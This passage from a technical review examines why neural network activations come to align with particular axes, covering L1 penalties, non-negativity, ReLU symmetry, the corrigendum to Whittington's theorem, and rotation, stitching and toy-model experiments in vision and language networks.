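The Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, is a smoother example of a sparse variable. With variance 1 it has $E|s| = 0.707$, and the sum of two independent copies has a mean absolute value of 1.061, so the penalty is 1.414 on the original axes and 1.500 on axes rotated by 45 degrees. For a uniform variable, which takes all values between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$ equally often, the corresponding averages are 0.866 and 1.155, so the penalty falls from 1.732 to 1.633 after the rotation. Rotating two independent Gaussians of equal variance produces two independent Gaussians of the same variance, so their penalty is the same on all axes.

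| Each variable | L1 cost, true axes | L1 cost, turned 45° | Kurtosis, true axes | Kurtosis, turned 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active 10% of the time | 0.632 | 0.850 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Laplace | 1.414 | 1.500 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian | 1.596 | 1.596 | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform | 1.732 | 1.633 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

(Kurtosis here describes one coordinate across many inputs, not the entries of one activation vector.)

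So the L1 penalty finds the true axes when the variables are sparse, is indifferent when they are Gaussian, and favours the mixture when they are uniform. For uniform variables, 45 degrees is in fact the cheapest angle of all. If $\theta$ is the angle of rotation, up to 45 degrees, the cost is

$$\sqrt{3}\left(\frac{2}{3}\cos\theta + \frac{1}{3\cos\theta}\right),$$

which falls steadily until $\cos^2\theta = \frac{1}{2}$.

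The penalty also favors the true axes more strongly for some distributions than for others. Turning the axes by 5 degrees raises the penalty by about 7 percent for the variable that is usually zero, but by only 0.3 percent for the Laplace variable. The difference comes from exact zeros. A unit that was zero for 90 percent of inputs becomes nonzero for some of them after even a tiny rotation, so the penalty has a sharp corner at the true axes instead of a smooth minimum.

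A penalty on fourth powers also breaks the symmetry, but in the opposite direction. When the variables have variance 1, the penalty equals the sum of their two kurtoses, which for Laplace variables is 12 on the true axes and 9 after the rotation. Minimizing it would therefore mix sparse variables and separate uniform ones.

### Independent components and sparse coding

The last two columns of the table are the basis of independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent signals from linear mixtures of them. ICA usually begins by rescaling the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. What remains unknown is a rotation, exactly as in the example. Mixing independent variables brings them closer to a Gaussian, so ICA looks for the rotation whose coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues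 (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, summarise the condition under which this provably works: the sources must not be Gaussian. (One Gaussian source among others is harmless, but nothing can separate two.)

ICA can move away from the Gaussian in either direction. It can recover uniform variables by looking for low kurtosis and sparse ones by looking for high kurtosis. The L1 penalty moves only towards the sparse side, so it amounts to ICA with an assumption about the sources built in. *Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) spells out this assumption. Minimising an L1 penalty on hidden variables $v$ is the same as finding their most probable values under a Laplace prior, because

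$$p(v) \propto e^{-\alpha \lVert v \rVert_1} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad -\log p(v) = \alpha \lVert v \rVert_1 + \text{constant}.$$

A Gaussian prior gives a squared penalty, which does not change when the hidden variables are rotated. *RG-Flow* (2020), a generative model of images, replaced the usual Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior because training under the Gaussian did not favor any one rotation of the hidden variables over another.

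Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied the sparse assumption to photographs in 1996. Their method, sparse coding, learns a set of small image patterns so that a weighted sum of a few of them reproduces any patch of a natural image. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights, such as the sum of their absolute values. The patterns it learned were short, localised edges at various orientations, similar to the stimuli that excite simple cells in the visual cortex. The result depended on the images as well as the penalty, because any given edge appears in few patches. *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling* (2022) describes sparsity as only a partial solution to the rotation problem, because it eliminates many but not all of the equivalent descriptions.

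If the variables really are Gaussian, identifying their axes requires information from outside the activations. *DSReg* (2026) includes a test in which the hidden variables were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Three standard methods that use only the activations, including FastICA, did no better than leaving the axes unrotated. A criterion that also used how the observed variables respond to movement along each axis came close to the best achievable result.

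### Variables that occur together

The calculation so far assumed independence. The two features from the start, "contains a digit" and "is in French", show what happens without it. Leave out the texts with neither feature, which cost nothing on any axes, and let $p$ be the share of the remaining texts that have both. A text with one feature costs 1 on the native axes and a text with both costs 2, so the average is $1 + p$. On axes turned by 45 degrees, every text costs $\sqrt{2}$. The native axes are therefore cheaper only if

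$$p < \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41.$$

If more than 41 percent of these texts are French texts with a digit, the L1 penalty is lower on the axes that mix the two features. Between 0 and 45 degrees, the penalty at angle $\theta$ is $(1+p)\cos\theta + (1-p)\sin\theta$, which is lowest at one end of the range. The native axes are still a local minimum, because a small turn in either direction raises the penalty.

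Adding texts with neither feature doesn't change the threshold, so the result in this example depends on how often the features appear alone when they appear at all, rather than on rarity itself. Independent features appear alone more often when they are rarer. If they are equally frequent, they stay below the threshold as long as each is present in less than about 59 percent of texts. Two rare features that nearly always appear together exceed it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains why sparsity helps using the most favourable case, in which only one coordinate tends to be active at a time and most rotations therefore destroy the sparsity.

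Statisticians have long faced a closely related problem in factor analysis, where they rotate a table of loadings, the numbers that describe how strongly each observed variable depends on each hidden one. There the loadings are sparse instead of the activations. In *Beyond Vintage Rotation*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that smooth, symmetric criteria for choosing the rotation, including the widely used varimax, can miss the true sparse loadings even when the search starts at them. The error depends only on the true loadings, so statisticians cannot estimate it from the data and remove it. In the paper's simulation, varimax came fairly close to the true loadings but was visibly biased.

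The replacement has a sharp corner at zero, as the absolute value does. It also requires that, for each hidden variable, more observed variables depend on that variable alone than point in any one mixed direction. In the example, the corresponding condition would be that French texts without a digit and non-French texts with a digit are each more common than French texts with a digit.

### Non-negative activity at low energy

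A second mechanism can align neurons with variables that aren't sparse at all. It requires activations that can't fall below zero, as after a ReLU, together with pressure to keep activity low. Theorem 1 of Whittington and colleagues makes this precise. Take independent factors $e_1, \dots, e_k$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, each ranging from $-a$ to $a$, and neurons that are linear functions of the factors plus a bias:

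$$z = Me + b, \qquad z_j \geq 0.$$

The variances of the neurons must add up to a fixed number $C$, which rules out the trivial solution of no activity. Among the codes that satisfy these conditions, those with the lowest energy (mean squared activity, $E\lVert z \rVert^2$) have at most one non-zero entry in each row of $M$, so each neuron responds to at most one factor.

The proof comes down to the size of the bias. A neuron's mean square is its variance plus the square of its mean. The total variance is fixed, and the mean equals the bias because the factors average zero. To keep the neuron from going negative, the bias has to offset the lowest value the factors can produce. Independent factors sometimes all take their worst values at once, so the bias of neuron $j$ must be at least $a \sum_k |M_{jk}|$. With the bias at exactly this value, the energy is

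$$E\lVert z \rVert^2 = \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right) C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \neq l} |M_{jk}||M_{jl}|.$$

The first term is the same for every code, and the second is zero only if no neuron mixes two factors.

For two factors uniform on $[-1, 1]$, we have $a = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/3$. With one neuron for each factor, each neuron needs a bias of 1. With the rotated pair $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ and $0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2$, each needs a bias of $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$.

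| | Aligned | Mixed (0.8 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, non-negative activations | 2.67 | 4.59 |
| L1 cost, non-negative activations | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| L1 cost without the bias, either sign allowed | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The last two rows apply the same penalty to the same variables and reach opposite conclusions. Without a bias, the L1 penalty favours the mixture, as it always does for uniform variables. But the absolute value of a non-negative number is the number itself, so for non-negative activations the L1 cost is simply the mean activity, which here is the sum of the biases:

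$$E\lVert z \rVert_1 = a \sum_{j,k} |M_{jk}|.$$

The formula depends only on the distribution's range, not its shape. Among rotations, this sum is smallest when $M$ only reorders the factors and flips signs. Non-negativity and an L1 penalty together can therefore separate variables that an L1 penalty alone would mix.

However, squared activity penalises two factors for sharing a neuron, whereas the L1 penalty penalises one factor for occupying two neurons. Suppose we split the two mixed neurons into four, each carrying one factor at strength 0.8 or 0.6. The energy falls from 4.59 to 2.67, but the L1 penalty stays at 2.8. If we then merge the two neurons for each factor into one of strength 1, the energy stays at 2.67 and the L1 penalty falls to 2.0. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory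 to other penalties on activity, with a caveat about L1. Its proof splits mixed neurons, so for L1 it guarantees only that separate neurons are no worse than mixed ones. In the example, separate neurons have a lower L1 penalty only after the merge.

### Does sparsity separate factors or not?

Whittington and colleagues tested the mechanism in linear networks with one hidden layer of 188 units. The inputs were six independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, mixed by an orthogonal matrix. Instead of fixing the variance, training penalized squared weights so that the network could not shrink its activity and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate. Separate groups of units formed for the six factors when training combined non-negativity, low activity and small weights. Without any one of these three constraints, individual units still responded to several factors. In ReLU networks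 with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the inputs were linear mixtures, but only the later layers did when the inputs were cubed.

They also report that sparsity constraints did not separate the factors at any strength they tried, and conclude that ReLU helps by keeping activations non-negative, not by making them sparse. They explain this geometrically. Points in the plane with equal L1 norm form a diamond, while two independent uniform variables fill a square, which fits best inside a diamond after a 45-degree turn. This is the uniform row of the first table. The experiment confirms the L1 prediction for such factors, but the appendix's heading, "Sparsity does not promote disentanglement", is broader than the evidence.

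In another experiment in the same appendix, Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input through a narrower hidden layer, on six categories, only one of which could be present at a time. This time an L1 penalty on the hidden layer did give the categories separate neurons, as did the combination of non-negativity and low energy. Categories that never occur together are the most favourable case for an L1 penalty, so the two results are consistent given how the variables were distributed in each experiment.

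Dorrell and colleagues show that when activations must be non-negative, factors need not be independent to get separate neurons, as long as their extreme values can occur together. Suppose a neuron adds two uncorrelated factors, each with a lowest value of $-1$. If both can be at their lowest at the same time, the neuron needs a bias of 2 to stay non-negative. Its squared bias is then 4, compared with a total of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ for two separate neurons. If the data never contain that combination and the lowest sum is $-1.3$, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.3, and its squared bias of $1.3^2 = 1.69$ is lower than the total for separate neurons.

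The full theorem includes a correction for correlated factors and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for linear autoencoders. In one demonstration, deleting a single data point at a corner of the range turned a separated code into a mixed one. Nonlinear networks showed the same tendency. In one task, a network took an image with a single lit pixel as input and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within that region. Removing combinations of extreme values from the data mixed these two variables much more than introducing correlations that left the range intact.

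Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge that a condition which can depend on one data point is fragile. Their theory assumes perfect reconstruction, but a real network might reconstruct a very rare input imperfectly if that reduces its activity on all the others. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) gives the first necessary and sufficient condition for a unique solution to a related problem, a form of semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which expresses data as a product of non-negative activities and unrestricted weights.

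### The correction to Whittington's second theorem

In Theorem 1 the neurons have direct access to the factors. Theorem 2 covers a network that receives only a linear mixture $x = De$ and has to reproduce it exactly through a linear readout, $x = Wz + b_x$. If the columns of $D$ are orthogonal and of equal length, and the readout weights have a fixed total size, each neuron in the lowest-energy non-negative code again encodes at most one factor.

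This theorem was false as first published. Whittington and colleagues have since issued a corrigendum, crediting Jacob Zavatone-Veth with finding the error. The original omitted the assumption that the neurons are linear functions of the factors, and it required only that the readout weights be finite. Under that weaker requirement, no code has the lowest energy, because one can always reduce the energy further by halving the activity and doubling the weights. Theorem 1 assumed linearity from the start and remains valid.

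Their counterexample uses four neurons for two factors uniform on $[-1, 1]$. Let $u = (e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and let the neurons output

$$\text{ReLU}(u), \quad \text{ReLU}(-u), \quad \text{ReLU}(v), \quad \text{ReLU}(-v).$$

Subtracting the second output from the first gives $u$, and the difference between the other two gives $v$, so a linear readout recovers both factors. Each neuron responds to both factors, yet the energy is 2/3, half the 4/3 that the best linear code needs with readout weights of the same size. The linear code needs more energy because each neuron requires a constant bias to stay above zero. A pair of rectified neurons needs no bias because one represents the positive values and the other the negative values.

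This code has the lowest energy possible for a non-negative code in that setting, but others match it. Using $e_1$ and $e_2$ in place of $u$ and $v$ also gives 2/3, because at most one neuron in each pair is active, so the total is $u^2 + v^2$, the squared length of a vector, which rotation doesn't change. Once a network can use rectified pairs, low energy no longer distinguishes aligned codes from mixed ones.

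An L1 penalty does distinguish between them. The activity of a pair adds up to $|u|$, so the penalty is $E|u| + E|v|$, the quantity in the first table. Within this family of codes, it is lower for the true axes if the factors are sparse and lower for the mixture if they are uniform. The sparsity of the factors can therefore affect which axes the penalty selects in a ReLU layer with spare units. Whittington and colleagues state that their evidence for nonlinear codes is empirical.

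### Deriving the linear code instead of assuming it

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves an alignment theorem for classifiers in which linearity results from training. In its model of the data, each example has a class $y$, with all classes equally likely, and $n$ hidden variables that are non-negative and independent given the class. Each hidden variable follows an exponential distribution with its own rate $\lambda_i(y)$, so small values are common and large ones rare. An unknown invertible function turns the hidden variables $z$ into the input. The network maps the input to activations $h$, and a linear readout followed by softmax predicts the class.

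Theorem 4.3 states that the activations equal the hidden variables up to reordering and positive rescaling, under these further conditions:

- The layer has exactly as many neurons as there are hidden variables, and the classes differ enough for all the variables to matter.
- Activations are non-negative.
- The product of the rates, $\prod_i \lambda_i(y)$, is the same for every class, which means that all classes have equal entropy.
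- The variance of the activations within classes has a fixed total $C$.
- Training reaches the lowest possible classification loss and, among the solutions that do, the one with the lowest mean squared activity.

The exponential distributions make the classification problem linear. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ given $z$ is proportional to

$$\prod_i \lambda_i(y)\; e^{-\sum_i \lambda_i(y) z_i}.$$

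The product cancels because it is the same for all classes, so the log-odds between any two classes are linear in $z$. A network with the lowest possible loss must reproduce these log-odds through its linear readout. With no spare neurons, the only way to do so is $h = Az$ for an invertible matrix $A$. The exact number of neurons is essential here, since the counterexample to Whittington's theorem relied on spare ones. (For representations with fewer dimensions than hidden variables, Zhou and Klindt prove a separate theorem based on compressed sensing.)

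The rest of the proof resembles Whittington's. The hidden variables can take any non-negative values, including one large value and zeros elsewhere, so $A$ can't contain a negative entry without producing a negative activation. For an exponential variable, the variance equals the square of the mean. Writing $r_i = 1/\lambda_i(y)$ for the mean of variable $i$ in class $y$, the energy works out to

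$$E\lVert h \rVert^2 = 2C + 2\sum_j \sum_{i<k} A_{ji} A_{jk}\, E[r_i r_k].$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so the minimum is $2C$, reached only when every row of $A$ has a single non-zero entry. The hidden variables are sparse because of the assumed exponential distribution. Non-negativity and squared activity select the axes, and the theorem doesn't use an L1 penalty.

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem with five hidden variables and 100 classes. A fixed random network scrambled the variables into inputs, and a second network of the same shape, with either a linear or a ReLU output, learned to classify them. The first version of the test followed the theory loosely, since it drew the variables first and then assigned each example to the class with the nearest random prototype. In every condition, a linear map recovered the hidden variables from the activations almost perfectly. Single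 neurons came to match single variables only when the variables were sparse and the output was ReLU, and this took much longer. Neurons still mixed variables in networks with a linear output and in networks trained on variables spread over the surface of a sphere.

The slow convergence matters because the theorem describes only the best solution and doesn't show that training finds it. Zhou and Klindt measured alignment by pairing each neuron with a variable and averaging the correlations. Without weight decay, three of ten ReLU networks reached an average of 0.90 within a million updates. With weight decay of 0.03, all ten did, typically after about 130,000 updates.

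They then violated the assumptions one at a time, keeping weight decay at 0.03 except where noted.

| Change to the reference setting | Alignment of single neurons |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Hidden variables correlated within classes (0.5) | 0.968 |
| Gamma or Weibull distribution in place of exponential | 0.990 or 0.984 |
| Log-normal distribution | 0.668 |
| Unequal entropy across classes (standard deviation 2 nats) | 0.662 |
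| The same, with a bias in the readout | 0.962 |
| Sign of each hidden variable flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Sign flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |
| Leaky ReLU output | 0.987 |
| Linear output | 0.968 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |

Hidden variables that can be negative cause the most severe failure. The proof breaks at the step showing that $A$ has no negative entries, and in practice mixing is nearly complete. Unequal entropy is less serious than it first looks, because it only adds a constant to the log-odds of each class, which a readout with a bias can absorb. The log-normal result is harder to dismiss. A log-normal variable is also non-negative, with many small values and a few large ones, so being sparse in this loose sense is evidently not enough.

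The linear output's result, 0.968, is surprisingly high for a network whose activations may take either sign, though Zhou and Klindt caution that these runs don't test whether each assumption is necessary. Rotating those activations and adjusting the weights on both sides changes neither the classification loss nor the sum of squared weights, so the training objective doesn't favour the aligned axes. The preference must come from elsewhere, most likely from the optimiser, a variant of Adam that scales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes.

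## Experiments that rotate a layer or change its activation function

According to the symmetry argument, no choice of later weights can undo a rotation in front of a ReLU for every possible input. But a trained network receives only some of these inputs, and its later layers only have to be roughly right, so the proof doesn't establish how much a real network depends on its axes. Experimenters can rotate a trained layer and measure how much the rest of the network recovers, or change the activation function and check whether the axes change with it.

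### Rotating a trained layer

Godfrey and colleagues trained Myrtle CNN, a five-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The units of a convolutional layer are channels, each of which applies one filter at every position in the image, so rotating the layer mixes channels. The researchers multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a matrix, which changed the activations just before the ReLU, and froze the network up to that point. They then trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data, the same number as in the original training. The rotation penalty is the drop in accuracy from a baseline of about 87 percent.

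The experiment compared random orthogonal matrices with matrices from ReLU's intertwiner group, which shuffle the channels and multiply each by a random positive number. Both kinds make the next layer's old weights useless, but new weights can exactly reverse the effect of the second kind. Over ten repetitions, the second kind did much less damage, so the damage from the rotation wasn't just the result of disturbing a frozen layer.

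A small example shows why retraining can fail. Suppose two units receive $x$ and $-x$. After the ReLU, the next layer can add their outputs to get $|x|$. A 45-degree rotation before the ReLU turns the inputs into $\sqrt{2}\,x$ and 0. Both outputs are then zero whenever $x$ is negative, so the later layers cannot distinguish $-1$ from $-5$, however long they train. If the two units had swapped places instead, the next layer would only have to swap two weights.

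Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, applied the rotations cumulatively. They started from a Myrtle CNN with 92 percent accuracy, rotated the first layer before its ReLU, froze it and retrained everything after it. Then they rotated the second layer, froze the first two and retrained the rest, and so on through the network. For comparison, they left the same number of early layers at random weights and trained only the layers above. The two procedures raised the error by similar amounts, so the trained layers, once rotated, were about as useful to the rest of the network as untrained ones.

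Freezing and rotating a single layer also raised the error considerably, and more so for deeper layers. The first few layers tolerated rotation fairly well. This is weak evidence that their axes matter less, because vision networks often do well even with random weights in their early layers. The two studies are not fully independent, since Davis Brown worked on both and both used the same small architecture.

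These experiments show that the trained weights are fitted to the directions along which the ReLU acts, and in that sense the axes matter for the computation. They don't show that one set of neurons is better than all others. If the rotated layer had been free to train, it could have learned to reverse the rotation, and Brown and colleagues found in the same paper that networks trained from different random seeds do not end up with the same neurons. Neither experiment examined what any neuron responds to.

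### Removing the ReLU

Godfrey and colleagues tested interpretability separately using network dissection, which compares each unit's responses with a fixed list of visual concepts and counts the units that match one. The original network dissection study found fewer matches after rotating a layer of the image classifier AlexNet, and Godfrey and colleagues asked whether this effect depends on the ReLU.

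They used three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was ResNet-50, whose blocks each add their result to a running sum and then apply a ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without that final ReLU, and the third was ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point. They gradually rotated the activations from the native axes to a random orthogonal set, repeating the count along the way. This rotation changed only the description of the activations, so it did not affect the networks' accuracy.

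As the axes rotated, the number of interpretable units fell in the ordinary ResNet-50 but stayed the same in the modified network. Because the two networks differ in only one operation, this is the paper's most direct evidence that the ReLU makes native axes easier to interpret than rotated ones.

However, the networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units on any axes, so there was less of an advantage to lose. In ConvNeXt, the number of interpretable units rose with rotation, as it did for a convolutional layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet. If the native axes were arbitrary, they should have about as many interpretable units as random axes, not fewer. Something therefore still distinguishes the native axes, and the symmetry of the activation function doesn't explain it.

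Robinson (2025) reports that specialised neurons resembling those in the brain can emerge in layers with no nonlinearity on their output, so a layer does not need its own nonlinearity for its neurons to be selective.

Such a layer might inherit its axes from other layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest from a new random start. Freezing just two blocks made the neurons of the two networks match considerably better, both in ConvNeXt models trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Both architectures pass a running sum from block to block, and Brown and colleagues suggest that this sum can carry a choice of axes forward. That would explain Robinson's result, though nobody has shown that it does.

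Researchers can also weaken the nonlinearity gradually by using a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope $s$ instead of setting them to zero. At $s = 1$ it leaves its inputs unchanged, but at any other slope it has the same intertwiner group as ReLU, so the theory predicts a sudden change at $s = 1$. To look for this change, Godfrey and colleagues used stitching, which joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer. If the connecting layer can only reorder and rescale channels, the loss in accuracy indicates how far the two networks are from sharing the same neurons.

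For ordinary Myrtle CNNs, this restricted stitching reduced accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. In the leaky-ReLU networks, which used a different architecture, ResNet20, the reduction was similar at slopes below 1. That fits the prediction, but the networks with steeper slopes were also worse classifiers, with accuracy falling from about 89 percent at slopes up to 0.1 to 86.6 percent at 0.5, 73.0 percent at 0.9 and 41.8 percent at 1. Godfrey and colleagues found the results hard to interpret for this reason.

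They also stitched vision transformers at layer outputs, where there is no activation function. Here, reordering and rescaling greatly reduced accuracy, as one would expect if nothing fixes those axes.

### Known features in a toy network

Nobody has a complete list of the features in an image classifier, so a count of interpretable neurons always depends on the concepts someone thought to include. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem because the experimenters choose the features. They also allow a clean change of activation function. The two versions compute

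$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}\big(W^\top\,\text{ReLU}(Wx) + b\big),$$

where $x$ lists the feature strengths, $Wx$ is the input to the hidden layer and $x'$ is the reconstruction. The first version has a linear hidden layer, so its axes are arbitrary and a glance at the trained weights reveals no pattern. In the second version the features lined up with the neurons, either one to a neuron or in small, regular groups.

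So a ReLU can cause alignment, but how much it causes depends on the sparsity of the input. The outline of this result for ten features and five neurons appeared above. The full sequence also shows how many features each solution managed to represent:

| How often each feature is present | Neurons with a single feature | Features represented |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 |
| 20 to 50% | 3 | 6 |
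| 15% | 2 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 7 |
| 5 to 8% | 0 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10 |

This result differs from the earlier calculation, in which an L1 penalty separated exactly the sparse variables, because that calculation had as many neurons as variables. Here there are twice as many features as neurons, so the network must either ignore some features or let several share a neuron, and sharing causes less error as features get rarer.

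To see how much cheaper, take three equally important features $a$, $b$ and $c$ that are either 0 or 1, each present independently with probability $p$, and two neurons. The network could give $a$ and $b$ a neuron each and always guess $p$ for $c$. Its expected squared error is then $p(1-p)$. Or it could let the neurons output $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = a + c$, and read the features off as

$$a' = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1), \quad b' = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \quad c' = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1).$$

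This code is perfect as long as no more than one feature is present. If $b$ and $c$ occur together, it mistakes them for $a$, and the other combinations cause errors too. Adding these up gives an expected squared error of $5p^2 + p^3$, which is less than $p(1-p)$ when

$$p < \sqrt{10} - 3 \approx 0.16.$$

For features present 1 percent of the time, the shared code has about a twentieth of the error.

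The toy network avoids the nonlinearity of its hidden ReLU whenever possible, either by using a positive bias to keep the neurons switched on or, if it has no bias, by averaging over many features to imitate a bias. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem excludes such cases by counting a ReLU axis as used only if its input falls on both sides of zero and the next layer reads its output. If a task can't be solved with fewer than $m$ used axes in a layer of $d$ units, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the axes must match those of any other network that meets the theorem's conditions. A network that keeps all its neurons switched on has no used axes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of its axes match another network's.

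The network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values needs its ReLU. It computes $|x|$ as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which takes two neurons per feature, so its 40 neurons can handle only 20 of the 100 features unless features share neurons. When features were present 30 percent of the time, all the neurons were monosemantic. At 10 percent, a few were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent, all were highly polysemantic.

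At intermediate sparsity levels, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The main feature nearly always causes such a neuron's strongest activations, while any of its features could cause weak ones. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate the neuron most would probably call it monosemantic. Since this task needs the nonlinearity at every sparsity level, an axis can matter to the computation without being interpretable on its own.

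### Moving the privileged axes

In all these experiments the activation function acts along the native axes, so they can't separate the effect of the function from some other peculiarity of the axes in which the network is stored. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated them by building networks whose activation function acts along different axes. In the simplest case, it applies tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at $-1$ and $1$, along orthogonal unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$:

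$$\sigma(x) = \sum_i \tanh(x \cdot b_i)\, b_i.$$

If the vectors $b_i$ are the native axes, this is an ordinary tanh layer. With any other choice of $b_i$, the activation function no longer gives the native axes any special status.

The spotlight resonance method measures whether activations cluster around a given set of directions. It takes two of them, $b_\alpha$ and $b_\beta$, and turns a pointer through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle $\theta$ it records the share of activation vectors that lie within a fixed angle $\phi$ of the pointer:

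$$f(\theta) = \frac{\#\{h : \hat h \cdot R(\theta)\, b_\alpha \geq \cos\phi\}}{\text{number of activation vectors}},$$

where $\hat h$ is the activation vector scaled to length 1 and $R(\theta)$ is the rotation in that plane. If activations gather around orthogonal axes, the share peaks every 90 degrees, when the pointer passes an axis. If they avoid the axes, the peaks fall halfway between. Bird's main example sets $\cos\phi = 0.9$, which gives a cone reaching about 26 degrees from the pointer.

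The networks were autoencoders trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, a set of photographs. Bird tried to remove every other influence that might favour some axes, so he trained the networks using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, drew the initial weights from a normal distribution, and used no normalisation or regularisation. In the main example, the layer under study had 24 units and no activation function before it, so the tanh couldn't produce the clusters directly by squashing the activations. Any clustering had to come from the weights the encoder learned.

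The activations showed almost no signal before training, but after training the activations of held-out images clustered around the axes of the tanh. The peaks contained about 90 percent of the images in some planes and almost none in others. Bird repeated the measurement in a smaller network of 10 units, with the native axes and with random directions, and neither gave a comparable signal.

Part of this result follows from symmetry. If the axes are orthogonal, the weights on either side of the tanh can absorb its rotation, and gradient descent (though not Adam) updates the rotated weights in the same way as the originals. A network with a rotated tanh therefore learns a rotated copy of what an ordinary network would learn from correspondingly rotated starting weights. If activations cluster around the axes of an ordinary tanh, they must also cluster around the new axes of a rotated one.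 Symmetry doesn't predict that training produces clusters around the axes in the first place.

It also can't predict what happens when the special directions aren't orthogonal. Bird tried sets of $n + 1$ evenly spaced directions in $n$ dimensions, such as the three directions from the centre of a triangle to its corners. Activations avoided these directions in the small networks and gathered around them in the larger ones. With four times as many directions as units, activations gathered around the directions in one network and avoided them in another, though the avoidance appeared only with a cone of about 53 degrees. The activation function determined which directions stood out, but not whether activations gathered around them or avoided them.

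Bird suggests that a network might avoid the axes to gain capacity, but presents this only as a possible explanation. With $n$ units, there are $2n$ directions along the axes, counting both signs, but $2^n$ directions in which all the units are equally active. For 10 units, these counts are 20 and 1,024. Using the larger set would cause more interference. If activations do lie between the axes, the basis is statistically privileged, but each unit is active for many different inputs, so this kind of privilege doesn't make single neurons easier to interpret.

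The experiment gives much stronger evidence about where activations cluster than about what the clusters mean. Bird selected a few axes by hand and ranked the image classes by how strongly they activated each one. One axis seemed to separate scenes with sky or water from woodland, another separated vehicles from household pets, and a third perhaps responded to eyes. These are subjective readings of ten class averages, and other axes showed no such pattern. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the clustering improves the network's reconstructions.

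### Training towards or away from another network's axes

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether privileged axes improve performance. They trained 180 networks to classify CIFAR-10 images, 100 with the AlexNet architecture and 80 with Myrtle CNN. Besides the classification loss, each network had a second objective that rewarded or penalised alignment between one of its layers and the same layer of a reference network. They measured alignment with Khosla and Williams's soft matching measure, which depends on the responses of single neurons. Each network trained for 20 passes through the data.

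For every layer, the networks trained towards the reference classified images more accurately than those trained away from it. Each comparison involved 20 networks, and every difference was statistically significant ($p < 10^{-4}$). The gap in accuracy grew with depth, as did the damage from rotation in Brown and colleagues' experiment. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that privileged axes help performance when a network has nonlinear activation functions.

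The gap may have other causes. The soft matching measure also depends on the overall geometry of the activations, so a network trained to lower its score may end up with different information in the layer as well as different axes. The reference network has also already learned something useful about images, so copying its activations could help a new network learn even if the axes made no difference. A fairer test would be to train one group of networks towards the reference activations and another towards a randomly rotated copy of them, since both targets contain the same information and have the same geometry. If the first group did better, the axes would be the likely reason.

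In a companion abstract, Khosla and colleagues list more specific benefits of the privileged axes found in brains and vision networks: fewer active neurons, less wiring to downstream neurons, and better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The first two benefit the computation and hold only for particular axes, because a rotation can turn one active neuron into many.

### Comparisons in language models

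Most of these interventions used small image networks. The closest recent evidence from language models comes from comparing already trained models. It concerns the residual stream, which, unlike the ReLU layers discussed above, has no nonlinearity.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared separately trained transformers with the same architecture. The models ranged from one with 104,000 parameters, trained on strings of nested brackets, to nine versions of the 70-million-parameter language model Pythia. To a first approximation, the axes of their residual streams were random rotations of one another, as expected from the symmetry argument. A single matrix multiplication per pair of models corrects for the difference.

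The approximation isn't perfect, since de Varda and colleagues found a small preference for the native axes in the residual stream. They tracked this preference through training in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 29 checkpoints, they correlated the units of two models of the same size trained with different random seeds, then repeated this after a random rotation. Before training, the native axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. After 143,000 steps it was 0.014, and most of the increase came after step 30,000.

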